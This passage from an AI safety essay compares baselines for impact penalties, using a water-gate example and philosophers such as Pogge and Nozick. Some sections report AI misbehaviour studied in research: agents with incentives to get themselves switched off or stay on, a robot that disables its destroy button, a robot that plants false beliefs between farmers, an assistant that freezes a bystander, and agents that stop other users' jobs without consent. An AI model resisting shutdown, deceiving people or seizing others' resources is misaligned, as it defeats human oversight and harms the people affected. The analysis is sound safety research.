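If the agent ignores the court and leaves the gate at (9, 1), B has as much water as before but 3 units less than the court awarded. Whether this harms B depends on what B's share is compared with. The philosopher Thomas Pogge compares people's position with what justice requires, rather than with what they had before or would otherwise have had. An impact penalty based on Pogge's view would use a just baseline, meaning what people are owed.

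### Three ways to measure harm

Pogge argues that affluent countries harm the world's poor by imposing unjust rules on trade, borrowing and the sale of natural resources. To harm people is to make them worse off than they would be in some other situation, so the argument needs a baseline. Patten's *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?* describes the two usual baselines, an earlier time and what would have happened without the supposed cause. Pogge's *Baselines for Determining Harm* instead uses a standard of justice, by which the poor are harmed if they are worse off than anyone would be under a just global order.

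The starting-state baseline is an earlier time, and both inaction baselines are versions of what would otherwise have happened. Pogge's baseline has no standard counterpart among impact penalties. It also involves imagining a different world, but Pogge chooses that world because its rules are just, not because it would have come about. (Sunstein's living wage works in the same way.)

The philosopher Mathias Risse had pointed out how much human welfare has improved over the last few centuries. Pogge replies that even if the proportion of slaves in the United States population had been falling in 1845, their food improving and their owners becoming less brutal, a slave's claim to freedom would have been no weaker. The historical comparison also depends on whether one measures the number of poor people or their share of the population. According to World Bank figures that Pogge cites, the number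 of people living on less than $2 a day rose from 2,497 million in 1987 to 2,505 million in 2004, while their share of the world's population fell from 50% to 39%.

Risse also doubts that anyone can know how people would have fared without, for example, the European conquests. Pogge readily agrees, because a comparison that nobody can make can't count against the poor. This uncertainty is a problem for designers of an impact penalty, because an inaction baseline needs a forecast at every step. The forecast is easy for one day at a water gate and much harder for an agent that runs for decades.

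To show what history contributes, Pogge imagines people who have just come into existence, with wealth divided as it is now. The powerful insist on taking 80% of everything produced instead of 79%, although the poor need the extra 1% for secure access to basic necessities. Pogge thinks hardly anyone would defend the powerful in this case, so people who defend the same division in the actual world must believe that its history has strengthened the claim of the rich. A could well believe this about the water if A's grandparents dug the channel, and would then reject a standard of justice that ignores their work.

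### The even split as a baseline

Suppose the designers decide that each farmer is owed 5 units. If the penalties are based on absolute differences and the court's reform is due tomorrow, they are as follows.

| Split the agent leaves | From the starting state (9, 1) | From inaction (6, 4) | From what is owed (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old split (9, 1) | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Reform (6, 4) | 6 | 0 | 2 |
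| Even split (5, 5) | 8 | 2 | 0 |

An agent with the just baseline overrules the court in B's favour. It also protects B from eviction, because the penalty is 10 if B is evicted (10, 0) and 8 if B stays (9, 1). If it finds a new unit of water, so that each farmer is owed 5.5, it gives the unit to B, which makes the penalty 7 instead of 9. It closes the bypass after the repair, because a baseline of (5, 5) does not shift to include the agent's own past redistributions, as the stepwise baseline does.

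The drawback is that doing nothing no longer has a penalty of zero. An idle agent at (9, 1) loses 8 points at every step for a shortage that A caused, so the baseline no longer separates the agent's effects from everyone else's. It also gives the agent an incentive to influence whether it gets switched off. If the losses end at shutdown, the agent has a reason to get itself switched off. It has a reason to stay on until it has moved the gate if the designers also count the losses after shutdown.

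### A slave owner's offer

The same act can be judged in opposite ways depending on whether it is compared with what normally happens or with what ought to happen. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day. One day the owner proposes to skip the beating if the slave does an unpleasant task, which the slave would mind less than the beating. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) examines Nozick's treatment of this case.

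Suppose the beating is worth −10 to the slave and the task −4. Compared with a normal day, when the slave is beaten, the proposal makes him better off by 6, so it looks like an offer. In the morally expected course of events, he would be neither enslaved nor beaten. Compared with that baseline, the proposal makes him worse off by 4, so it looks like a threat. Nozick thought the moral comparison was the right one here.

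Nozick sometimes measured from the normal course of events instead of the morally expected one. In another case, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 demands an unpleasant task as well. Although the dealer ought not to sell the drug at all, Nozick measured from the usual sale and called the demand a threat. He used whichever baseline the victim would prefer, which is the morally expected course of events for the slave and the normal one for the addict.

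That rule works when only one person receives the proposal. In the water gate example, A would choose (9, 1) from the three baselines in the table and B would choose (5, 5). A designer who wanted to follow the victim's preference would first have to decide which of them was the victim.

Zimmerman has a more general objection to moral baselines. Nozick's later view was that workers who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation act freely, provided everyone else has acted within their rights. On that definition, one has to settle whether the economic system is just before one can tell whether it coerces anybody, and by then, Zimmerman says, nobody would care about the answer. A just baseline is circular in the same way. The penalty of 8 for leaving the gate at (9, 1) gives A no independent reason to think the split is unfair, because it is based on the designers' view that each farmer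 is owed 5 units. This circularity matters less in designing a machine than in making an argument, because designers who already hold that view may simply want an agent that acts on it.

### Water that nobody owned

Nozick, whose theory of property builds on Locke's, uses a baseline again to explain how a person can come to own something that belonged to nobody. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) holds that taking it is legitimate if the people who can no longer use it freely are no worse off than if it had stayed unowned, or if the taker compensates them. A person therefore may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. The same limit applies to an owner whose water hole becomes the only one because all the others dry up.

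Nozick expected that a free market would not break the rule in practice, because almost everyone does better in one than they would in a society without private property, which would produce very little. But he admitted that the baseline needed more work, and asked, "Lockean appropriation makes people no worse off than they would be how?"

Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, objects that continued common use is only one of several relevant comparisons. In Cohen's example, someone encloses a common beach, picks up the litter every night and charges visitors a dollar a day. All the visitors prefer the clean beach at that price to the free, littered one, so the enclosure passes Nozick's test. But they may still be much worse off than they would have been under another arrangement. Cohen's student Michael Otsuka, quoted in the libertarian publication Mises Wire,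 argues that the test would let one person take all the land, provided that the wages everyone else earned left them no worse off than before.

Suppose nobody owned the farmers' channel at first. It was half blocked and gave each of them 1 unit. A then claimed it, cleared it, raised the total flow to 10 units and kept 9. B still gets 1 unit, so B has lost nothing by Nozick's test. But if B had claimed the channel first and done the same, B would now have 9 units. If they had owned it together, each with a veto, they might have agreed on 5 each. B's loss is therefore 0, 8 or 4 units, depending on which alternative is used as the baseline.

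A defender of Nozick can say that common use is the natural comparison, because A's claim took away only B's freedom to use the channel. This explains why B can't complain about losing the old trickle, but not why all 8 new units should go to whoever got there first. A may reply that clearing the channel earned them, but that reply relies on a view about what work deserves rather than on the baseline.

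### Harm below a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, give a formal definition of harm that could accommodate any of these comparisons. Each person has a default utility d, which is the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here u(o) is the person's utility in the actual outcome, and u(o′) is what it would have been had the agent acted differently. The harm is how far the actual utility falls below the default or the alternative, whichever is lower. If there are several alternatives, the one with the largest gap counts. The agent must also have caused the outcome.

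One example is a $100 restaurant bill where diners customarily tip 20%. A diner who has only $5 does the waiter no harm by tipping $5, because no available action would have given the waiter more. If that diner tipped $1, the harm would be $4. A diner with $30 does no harm by tipping the customary $20, even though $30 would have been better for the waiter.

Custom sets the default for the tip, but in the medical example the default depends on the patient. A doctor can prescribe a medicine that keeps the patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, or operate. Surgery has a 90% chance of curing the patient, with a utility of 1, and a 10% chance of killing the patient, with a utility of 0.

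| Default | Expected harm from medicine | Expected harm from surgery | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health (1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | Surgery |
| Stable on medicine (0.5) | 0 | 0.05 | Medicine |

These figures measure each outcome directly from the default, as Beckers and colleagues do. The full formula, which also depends on the alternative, changes the first row to 0.45 and 0.05 but doesn't change either choice.

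The higher default suits a patient who finds anything short of normal health unacceptable, and the lower one suits a patient who has got used to the medicine. But people can get used to having very little. If B has lived on 1 unit of water for years, a default based on B's expectations would be 1, and leaving B there would not count as harm. The formula does not require the default to be just, and Beckers and colleagues leave what should determine it to later empirical and philosophical work.

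Beckers and colleagues reject one possible default, which is close to an inaction baseline. An earlier definition by Richens, Beard and Thompson measures harm against what would happen if the doctor did nothing. In their example, a disease kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If the default is no treatment, the first harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered on their own. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who treated nobody would also harm nobody, although half the patients would die. With a cure as the default, they calculate that the first treatment harms 16% of patients and the second harms 20%.

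Beckers and colleagues' example of forced organ donation shows how much a default can leave unstated. Five patients will die without transplants, and a healthy man called Billy is walking past the hospital. Adding up everyone's welfare favours killing Billy for his organs. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by taking as the default that Billy and the patients all continue in their current state of health. Under that default, taking the organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

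This works only if a patient's current state of health includes dying of the illness. Suppose instead that the default is to stay ill but alive, with a utility of 0.5. The formula then counts each death as a harm of 0.5, because a transplant would have prevented it. The five deaths add up to 2.5, compared with 1 for killing Billy. The formula gives the answer almost everyone wants only if the default is good health for Billy and death for the patients. The obvious reason for choosing those defaults is that Billy has a right to his organs and the patients do not, which is a judgment about what each of them is owed.

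Beckers and colleagues also sketch a way to account for fairness across groups. The designer lists in advance the groups that a policy must not single out. If the average harm to any of these groups exceeds the average for everyone by a set margin, the designer adds a fixed penalty to the total harm. Suppose a policy does 1 unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, an average of 0.01. If the people harmed are a random sample of the population, the average for any large group will be close to 0.01. If they all belong to one listed group of 2,000 people, that group's average is 0.5 and the penalty probably applies.

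The rule compares only harm below the default, so it could catch a policy that always took water from the same village. But if the default for B and every other poor farmer is the water they have now, a policy that leaves them with that amount does them no harm by this measure, so there is no unequal harm to detect.

### An agent with a contested standard

Researchers turned to impact penalties because they couldn't write down everything people care about. But designers who want a just baseline have to write down what everybody is owed, which is one of the things people disagree about most. Even egalitarians could disagree about whether to divide resources equally between the farmers or equally per person. If A lives alone and B's household has five people, equal shares per person would give A about 1.7 units and B's household about 8.3.

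Patten argues that Pogge's standard faces a dilemma that also applies to the gate. One option is a procedural standard, which requires only fair rules. Suppose that 18 million people a year die of poverty-related causes and only 2 million would die under fair international rules. The unfair rules would then cause 16 million deaths, and even a libertarian would find it hard to deny that this was harm. But Patten does not find such a figure credible, because governments of poor countries also make decisions that keep people poor. Many people would still be poor under fair rules, and by this measure nobody abroad would be harming them.

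The other option is a substantive standard, under which nobody needlessly lacks essential goods. Ending harm in this sense would end avoidable poverty by definition. Patten objects that nearly every failure to help would then be a harm, so people who reject a duty to help have no reason to accept the standard.

At the water gate, a procedural standard could set the baseline at whatever the court awards. If the court's award of (6, 4) were the baseline, the agent would obey the court without having to judge how the water should be divided, and it would incur no penalty for obeying even if only the agent could reset the gate. But B would have no protection until somebody won a case. The even split is a substantive standard, and it would protect B immediately if the designers were right that the water should be divided that way.

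If the designers were wrong about what people are owed, the agent could do a great deal of damage. An agent with a mistaken just baseline and control of a thousand gates would have a reason to reset them all, whereas one with an inaction baseline mostly leaves things alone, so its designers' mistakes about justice mostly leave existing injustices in place. The impact penalty, which designers add to limit the damage from a badly written reward, would then be causing damage itself.

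They could reduce this danger by using the standard only as a limit. For example, they could use Beckers and colleagues' formula, with 5 units as each farmer's default, and compare each action only with doing nothing. The table shows the total harm to both farmers.

| What the agent does | Compared with every alternative | Compared only with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the reform (9, 1) | 4 | 3 |
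| Lets the reform through (6, 4) | 1 | 0 |
| Replaces the reform with an even split (5, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| Stops B's eviction (9, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the eviction happen (10, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Under the narrower comparison, the agent has a reason not to block the court but no reason to go further than the court did. It has no reason to save B from eviction, but it can do so without the penalty that an ordinary inaction baseline with absolute differences would impose. The formula also leaves A's water above 5 units unprotected. If a task needed 4 of A's 9 units, the agent could take them without a penalty, even if A was owed 7 and so lost 2 units that belonged to A.

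### Basic rights as a partial standard

Pogge responds to disagreement about justice with a minimal standard, which requires only that the rules people live under fulfil human rights as far as reasonably possible. Nearly everyone thinks justice requires more, but people can agree that rules which fail this standard are unjust without agreeing on what else justice requires. By this standard, slavery in 1845 was unjust however quickly conditions were improving.

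Suppose each farmer needs 2 units to live on, and the penalty counts only shortfalls below that minimum. The penalty is 2 at (10, 0), 1 at (9, 1), and 0 at (8, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 5). The agent then has a reason to stop the eviction and allow the reform, but no reason to impose an even split. Designers would need to know far less about justice to set this minimum than to set everyone's full share, and getting the minimum wrong would do less damage.

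The minimum doesn't help with disputes above it. If the court ordered a change from (7, 3) to (6, 4), the agent would be indifferent between obeying the court and blocking it. Designers could add an inaction baseline to cover such cases, but everything above 2 units would again depend on what was already going to happen. They would also have to weigh change from inaction against shortfall from the minimum. Stopping B's eviction adds 2 units of change and removes 1 unit of shortfall, so the agent stops it only if a unit of shortfall counts more than twice as much as a unit of change.

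Even the minimum is controversial, and Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, accepts that people disagree about whether there is a human right to basic necessities. Opponents argue that such a right would oblige everyone to supply everyone else. Pogge answers that the right could be narrower, requiring only that others do not foreseeably and avoidably deprive a person of a livelihood. Conservatives and libertarians also condemn some policies that do this, such as when a ruler takes half of the farmers' produce for export and leaves many of them to starve.

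This agreement would cover an agent that cut off the water B lives on, even on A's orders, but not one that stood by while A cut it off. A designer who wants a standard that most people accept can therefore forbid the agent to push anyone below the minimum. Requiring the agent to protect B from A as well means taking a side on whether there is a duty to help. Patten thinks it is better to state that duty openly than to stretch the concept of harm to include it.

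## The view that distribution belongs openly in the objective

Patten advises stating a duty to help openly, and the same advice could apply to distribution. Designers would specify in the agent's reward whose interests count, how to measure them and how to add them up, so anyone who disagreed could identify the choice they objected to. A few designs already do this, and researchers have compared some of them with a rule that closely resembles an impact penalty.

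### Four ways to add up welfare

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mostly consider an agent that finishes its task before anyone else acts, like a household robot that works while the residents are out. The agent doesn't know who will come next or what they will want. It has a list of value functions, each of which gives the total reward that someone could expect to collect from a given state onwards, and a probability P(V) for each value function V. On reaching its final state s_end, the agent receives

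reward = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s_end)

Here r₁ is the task reward and γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weigh the agent's own task against other people's prospects. If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else. The function F adds up the prospects and has four versions.

| Rule | F(s_end) |
|---|---|
| Expected welfare | Σ P(V) · V(s_end) |
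| Worst case | The lowest V(s_end) among all value functions with P(V) above zero |
| Losses only | Σ P(V) · min(V(s_end), V(s₀)) |
| Worst-off person | The lowest αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s_end) of any person i |

The losses-only rule is the one that resembles an impact penalty, with the initial state s₀ as its baseline. The worst-off rule replaces α₂ with a separate coefficient αᵢ for each person.

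Suppose that each farmer at the water gate has a value function equal to the base-2 logarithm of their water, and that the two functions are equally likely.

| Split the agent leaves | Expected welfare | Worst case | Losses only, from (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old split (9, 1) | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Reform (6, 4) | 2.29 | 2.00 | 1.29 |
| Even split (5, 5) | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1.16 |

The even split scores highest under expected welfare and under the worst case, while the old split scores highest under the losses-only rule. The scale also matters, because if the designer used plain units instead of logarithms, expected welfare would be 5 for every split and the agent would have no preference.

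The worst case and the worst-off person can differ when the agent is unsure what people want. Suppose A's prospects are certainly worth 3, while B's have a 90% chance of being worth 4 and a 10% chance of being worth 0. The worst case is B's 0, however unlikely. But B's prospects are worth 3.6 on average, so A is the worst-off person.

The coefficients in the worst-off rule can also have the opposite of their intended effect. At (6, 4), if a designer who cared more about B set B's coefficient to 10 and A's to 1, B's 4 units would count as 40 and A's 6 units as 6, so the agent would treat A as worse off. The coefficients work as intended only when the values are negative, as they are when each step loses a point.

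Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest further rules in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*. One is the generalized Gini function, which gives larger weights to people with worse prospects without ignoring the rest. If the poorer farmer has a weight of two thirds and the richer one third, and water is counted in plain units, the old split scores 3.67, the reform 4.67 and the even split 5. They also suggest letting the members of a group vote on what the agent should value for them.

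### The doll experiment

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested three of their rules on a board where several agents enter at different points to play with a doll. An agent loses 1 point for each step, so each agent scores higher when the doll is close to its own entrance. The first agent plays with the doll and then decides where to leave it for the others. The first agent's caring coefficients are 1 for itself and 10 for the rest.

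With the expected-welfare rule, the first agent moved the doll closer to most of the others. With the worst-case rule, it put the doll where the furthest agent would have the shortest possible walk. With the losses-only rule, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent, number 6.

To make the differences easier to see, suppose that four people enter a corridor at 0, 1, 2 and 10 metres, and that the doll starts at 8 metres.

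| Where the doll ends up | Each person's walk | Total | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (expected welfare) | 2, 1, 0, 8 | 11 | 8 |
| 5 (worst case) | 5, 4, 3, 5 | 17 | 5 |
| 8 (losses only) | 8, 7, 6, 2 | 23 | 8 |

Leaving the doll at 8 gives the largest total distance of the three options, and the longest walk is no shorter than if the doll were left at 2. Its only advantage is that nobody walks further than they would have at the start. The person at 10 is protected because the doll happened to start nearby. If it had started at 1, the same rule would have kept it there and left that person with a walk of 9.

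This is direct evidence for the critics' claim that leaving holdings alone is itself a distributive choice. Only the rule for adding up welfare changed, while the board, the task and the coefficients stayed the same. The losses-only rule produced a third division of access to the doll, alongside those produced by the two openly distributive rules. An inaction baseline would have given the same result as the losses-only rule if the doll would have stayed where it was without the agent.

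The experiment is a small illustration on a board that the researchers designed so that the rules would lead to different choices. The agents' choices follow from the formulas, so the result shows what the rules imply but not how often they would conflict in practice. It also doesn't settle which rule is right. Someone who thinks a machine has no authority to redistribute could accept that the losses-only rule favours agent 6 and still prefer it.

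A designer can also change the result by choosing whom to group together. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow one value function to represent several people. If one function measured both farmers' total water in plain units, its value would stay at 10 whichever farmer had the water, and the losses-only rule would not count B's eviction as a loss.

### The garden and the key

Two other experiments varied how much the agent cared about others. In one, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden. Alice, who owns the garden, loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The first agent gives itself and Bob a caring coefficient of 1. It walked through the garden when its coefficient for Alice was 0 and went around when that coefficient was 1.

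With a coefficient of 10 on Alice's points, the agent spent 50 points on a fence, which forced Bob to take the longer path too. Keeping Bob out saved Alice 20 points, which counted as 200. At a coefficient of 2, they would have counted as only 40, less than the 50 points spent on the fence. Whether Bob had to take the longer path therefore depended on the coefficient the designer chose for Alice.

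In the other experiment, two agents must each use the only key to a factory and then leave. If the first agent keeps the key, the second can't finish its task.

| Coefficient for the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so a coefficient slightly above 1/90 on the second agent's reward is enough to make the first return it. This is a strong case for including other people in the reward. Above a coefficient of 1, the first agent waits and lets the second use the key first. Whoever waits, the total is −58 and the worse-off agent gets −33. Neither figure favors one order over the other, so who waits depends on the designer's coefficients.

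Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may measure rewards on very different scales, and that it may be hard to find coefficients that correct for this. They also don't explain how an agent would get a realistic list of value functions. Designers who state a distributive rule openly still have to find out what people would gain or lose under it.

### Power as the range of goals a person can attain

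Heitzig and Potham try to avoid having to learn what each person wants. Their objective measures human power, which they define as people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Attainable utility preservation instead measures what the agent could achieve.

A goal is any set of states in which someone would regard it as achieved, such as those in which B's field has a rice crop. For each person h and each possible goal g, the robot estimates C, the chance that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, with a reduction for delay. The estimate takes account of people's mistakes and of what everyone else, including the robot, is likely to do. The person's power is then

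I_h = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over every possible goal

The parameter ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Ignoring delay, if B can reliably choose to grow either rice or beans, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2 and B has 1 bit of power. If instead B can only choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between a different pair of crops, B can attain each of four goals with probability ½. The sum is then 4 × (½)² = 1, so B has 0 bits.

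The robot combines everyone's power at a given moment with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h), summed over every person

Heitzig and Potham derived this formula from conditions that P must meet. People's identities must not matter. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise P, provided the transfer doesn't reverse their positions. Some losses must be so serious that no gain to an equally powerful person could make up for them. Adding an all-powerful person to the population must leave P unchanged, so a person's further gains count for less and less as their power grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that only this formula satisfies these conditions and a few more technical ones, apart from the choice of units. The designer still has to choose the inequality parameter ξ.

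### The formula at the water gate

If each farmer's power is the base-2 logarithm of their units of water and ξ is 1, the term 2^(−I) for each farmer is 1 divided by their units of water.

| Split | Sum of the two terms | P |
|---|---|---|
| Old split (9, 1) | 1/9 + 1/1 = 1.11 | −0.15 |
| Reform (6, 4) | 1/6 + 1/4 = 0.42 | 1.26 |
| Even split (5, 5) | 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.40 | 1.32 |

While B has only 1 unit, the sum stays above 1 and P stays below 0, however much water A has. If A has 9 units, B has 1, and the agent finds another, giving it to B raises P to 0.71, while giving it to A raises P only to −0.14. An impact penalty based on absolute differences favoured A with the same logarithmic scale.

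The robot chooses higher-scoring options more often, but it doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because they expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and maximising it could damage whatever it misses. A further parameter sets how strongly the robot favours the best option. If this is 5 and only the immediate result counts, the robot chooses the even split about 55% of the time, the court's reform about 45% and the old split less than 1%. It would therefore overrule the court more often than not, for a slight gain in equality.

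The formula doesn't always favour equal shares. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to split a resource equally unless large amounts give disproportionately more power. Suppose the only worthwhile crop needs 8 units, so a farmer with less has 0 bits of power and a farmer with 8 or more has 3. Splitting 10 units evenly between two farmers then gives P = −1, while giving one farmer 8 and the other 2 gives P = −0.17. The robot would therefore choose to let one farmer grow the crop, but the formula gives it no reason to favour either farmer.

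### Protecting a person's last choice

A person with 1 bit of power has, in effect, one choice between two certain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham state in a corollary that taking this choice away from one person, which reduces them from 1 bit to 0, can't be made up for by raising k others from 1 bit to any level if k is no greater than 2^ξ − 1.

When ξ is 1, a person with 1 bit adds ½ to the sum, so two such people add 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone adds 1, and the other still adds something above zero. The sum therefore rises and P falls, however powerful the other person becomes.

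In an earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 for this reason and related it to the idea of minimal individual rights. But at that value the guarantee holds only when one other person gains. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so the sum is 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits while the others rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25. This raises P, which gives the robot an incentive to take away the first person's last choice.

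Protecting that choice against gains to a million others would require ξ to be about 20. At that level the formula is almost the same as the worst-off rule and gives very little weight to anyone above the bottom. Designers who want to firmly protect one person in a large population must therefore either accept that most other people's gains will hardly count or add a separate rule about rights.

Trade-offs are much milder among people with many options. With ξ at 1, the robot could take one option from a person with 100 if it gave at least two to another person with 100, or at least five to someone with 200.

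### What the robot might do with this objective

Heitzig and Potham list several kinds of behaviour that people might not want, including redistributing power between people. They reply that the robot would do these things only when they increased total human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. That reply is convincing only if the measure captures what matters about power. The reply wouldn't satisfy A if A's claim to the water is based on history, because the formula doesn't include history.

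The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose the channel stays clear only if both farmers dredge it, and each will dredge only if they expect the other to. The robot could raise both farmers' power by telling each that the other had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people expect of others and what the robot predicts. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extended a method for avoiding physical side effects so that it also avoids some effects on beliefs. The extension works only in certain cases, and they still regard the problem as an important challenge.

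More seriously, the robot would often prevent people from destroying it. If a person can do more with the robot's help, destroying it permanently reduces that person's power. In one calculation, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without. The robot leaves its pause button working if the chance that the person will press it at any step is below about 1 in 11. It disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it. This objective therefore lacks the protection for off-switches that the absolute difference can offer.

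Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot should assume it may break down or become corrupted and start working against people. This assumption would give the robot a reason not to make people depend on it, but Heitzig and Potham don't prove that the robot would accept being destroyed. They call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach.

### Who chooses the numbers

Another objection is that this objective only moves the distributive judgment into its parameters. The designer chooses ξ, decides how much future power counts compared with present power, and lists the possible goals. Heitzig and Potham admit that some goals may come in many more variations than others. If the list contained forty varieties of A's usual crop and one of B's, A would appear far more powerful with the same amount of water. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state as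 a goal, but, as with relative reachability, weighting states equally doesn't ensure that people are weighted equally.

Defenders of this view reply that nobody can build an agent without such choices, and that it is better to make them openly. A critic who thinks ξ = 1 protects B too little can work out what ξ = 2 would change, whereas someone who objects to how an impact penalty treats B first has to discover that the baseline is responsible. This is a good argument for openness, but openness doesn't give the farmers any say in the choice. The designer's employer could still set ξ close to zero, which would give the division of power almost no weight in the agent's objective.

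Heitzig and Potham also leave for later work how much control people have over other people's power. Two villages could have the same P even if only one of them had a farmer who could cut off a neighbour's water at will.

### A floor that brings the baseline back

Designers may want an agent that mainly helps its principal and only has to avoid reducing human power. Heitzig and Potham consider using their measure to set such a limit. One version requires that long-term power never fall below its initial level, and another that it never decrease. They warn that such a requirement may sometimes be impossible to satisfy.

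The initial level is a starting-state baseline for total power. For simplicity, treat P as the measure of long-term power, and suppose an agent starts work at (9, 1), where P is −0.15, and must keep P from falling below that level. The agent may allow the court's reform because it raises P to 1.26. If A then asks for the 3 units back, the agent may return them, because (9, 1) still meets the limit. If the agent had started work the day after the reform, the limit would have been 1.26 and the agent would have had to refuse.

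Under the rule that power must never decrease, the limit would rise with the reform, and the agent would have to refuse in either case. This limit also starts from whatever power people had when the agent began, but it is less conservative than an impact penalty because it never counts a more equal split as damage and doesn't require anyone to keep what they had. However, it wouldn't give the agent a reason to improve on (9, 1).

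### Assistants that help one person among several

Most assistants work for one user in a space shared with other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes experiments in which an assistant's objective covers only that user. The test worlds are 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each try to reach their own goals. Empowerment here means how much a person's actions affect where they will be three steps later.

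The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They tested each kind on 100 random layouts at each of four levels of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
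| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The highest figure may come from the assistant treating the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, which it could remove by freezing the bystander for three steps at a time. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because they calculated empowerment as if the bystander moved at random.

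These figures also depend on a baseline. The researchers compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it never helped the user. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so leaving it counted as disempowerment. If the baseline had been an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box would have counted as having no effect.

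The researchers then tried an objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. They tested it on 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize", so equal weighting is only one possible choice. Users might also avoid an assistant that served them less well to benefit a bystander, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave bystanders out of the objective.

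Heitzig and Potham have tested their objective only in a small grid with one human. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This is encouraging evidence that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but with only one human, the inequality parameter played no role.

### Evidence from outside toy worlds

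No published experiment seems to have tested how a baseline, or an explicit rule for adding up people's interests, affects how much real people each receive. Two studies from 2026 measure how AI agents affect the distribution of benefits in more realistic settings, but neither used an impact penalty.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave simulated researchers their own language-model agents and a shared computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work in total, so they would have scored higher on a measure based only on that total.

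Paliskara and colleagues also measured how evenly results were spread among users, with an index that equals 1 when everyone does equally well and, with four users, 0.25 when only one gets anything. By this index, the farmers' old split scores 0.61 and the reform 0.96. Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. A single Opus 5 agent serving every user achieved 64% of the best possible total, while a team with a separate agent for each user achieved 30%.

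In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did, in markets where the median price was $12. The employees exchanged goods only according to the results of a market in which everyone had Opus, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent.

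The employees rated individual deals as almost equally fair under the two models, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. Designers who wait for complaints before correcting an unfair objective could therefore leave it in place for a long time.

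## Whether what exists deserves a presumption in its favour

People who do badly under an arrangement may not complain about it, partly because people tend to prefer what they already have. If this preference is a mistake, designers who measure an AI's impact against the present may be building that mistake into the AI. But if existing things have a real claim to be kept, such a baseline may be sensible. Sunstein gives the present no credit merely for existing, while some conservative philosophers do. Designers of impact penalties rarely discuss the question.

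### How strongly people favour what they have

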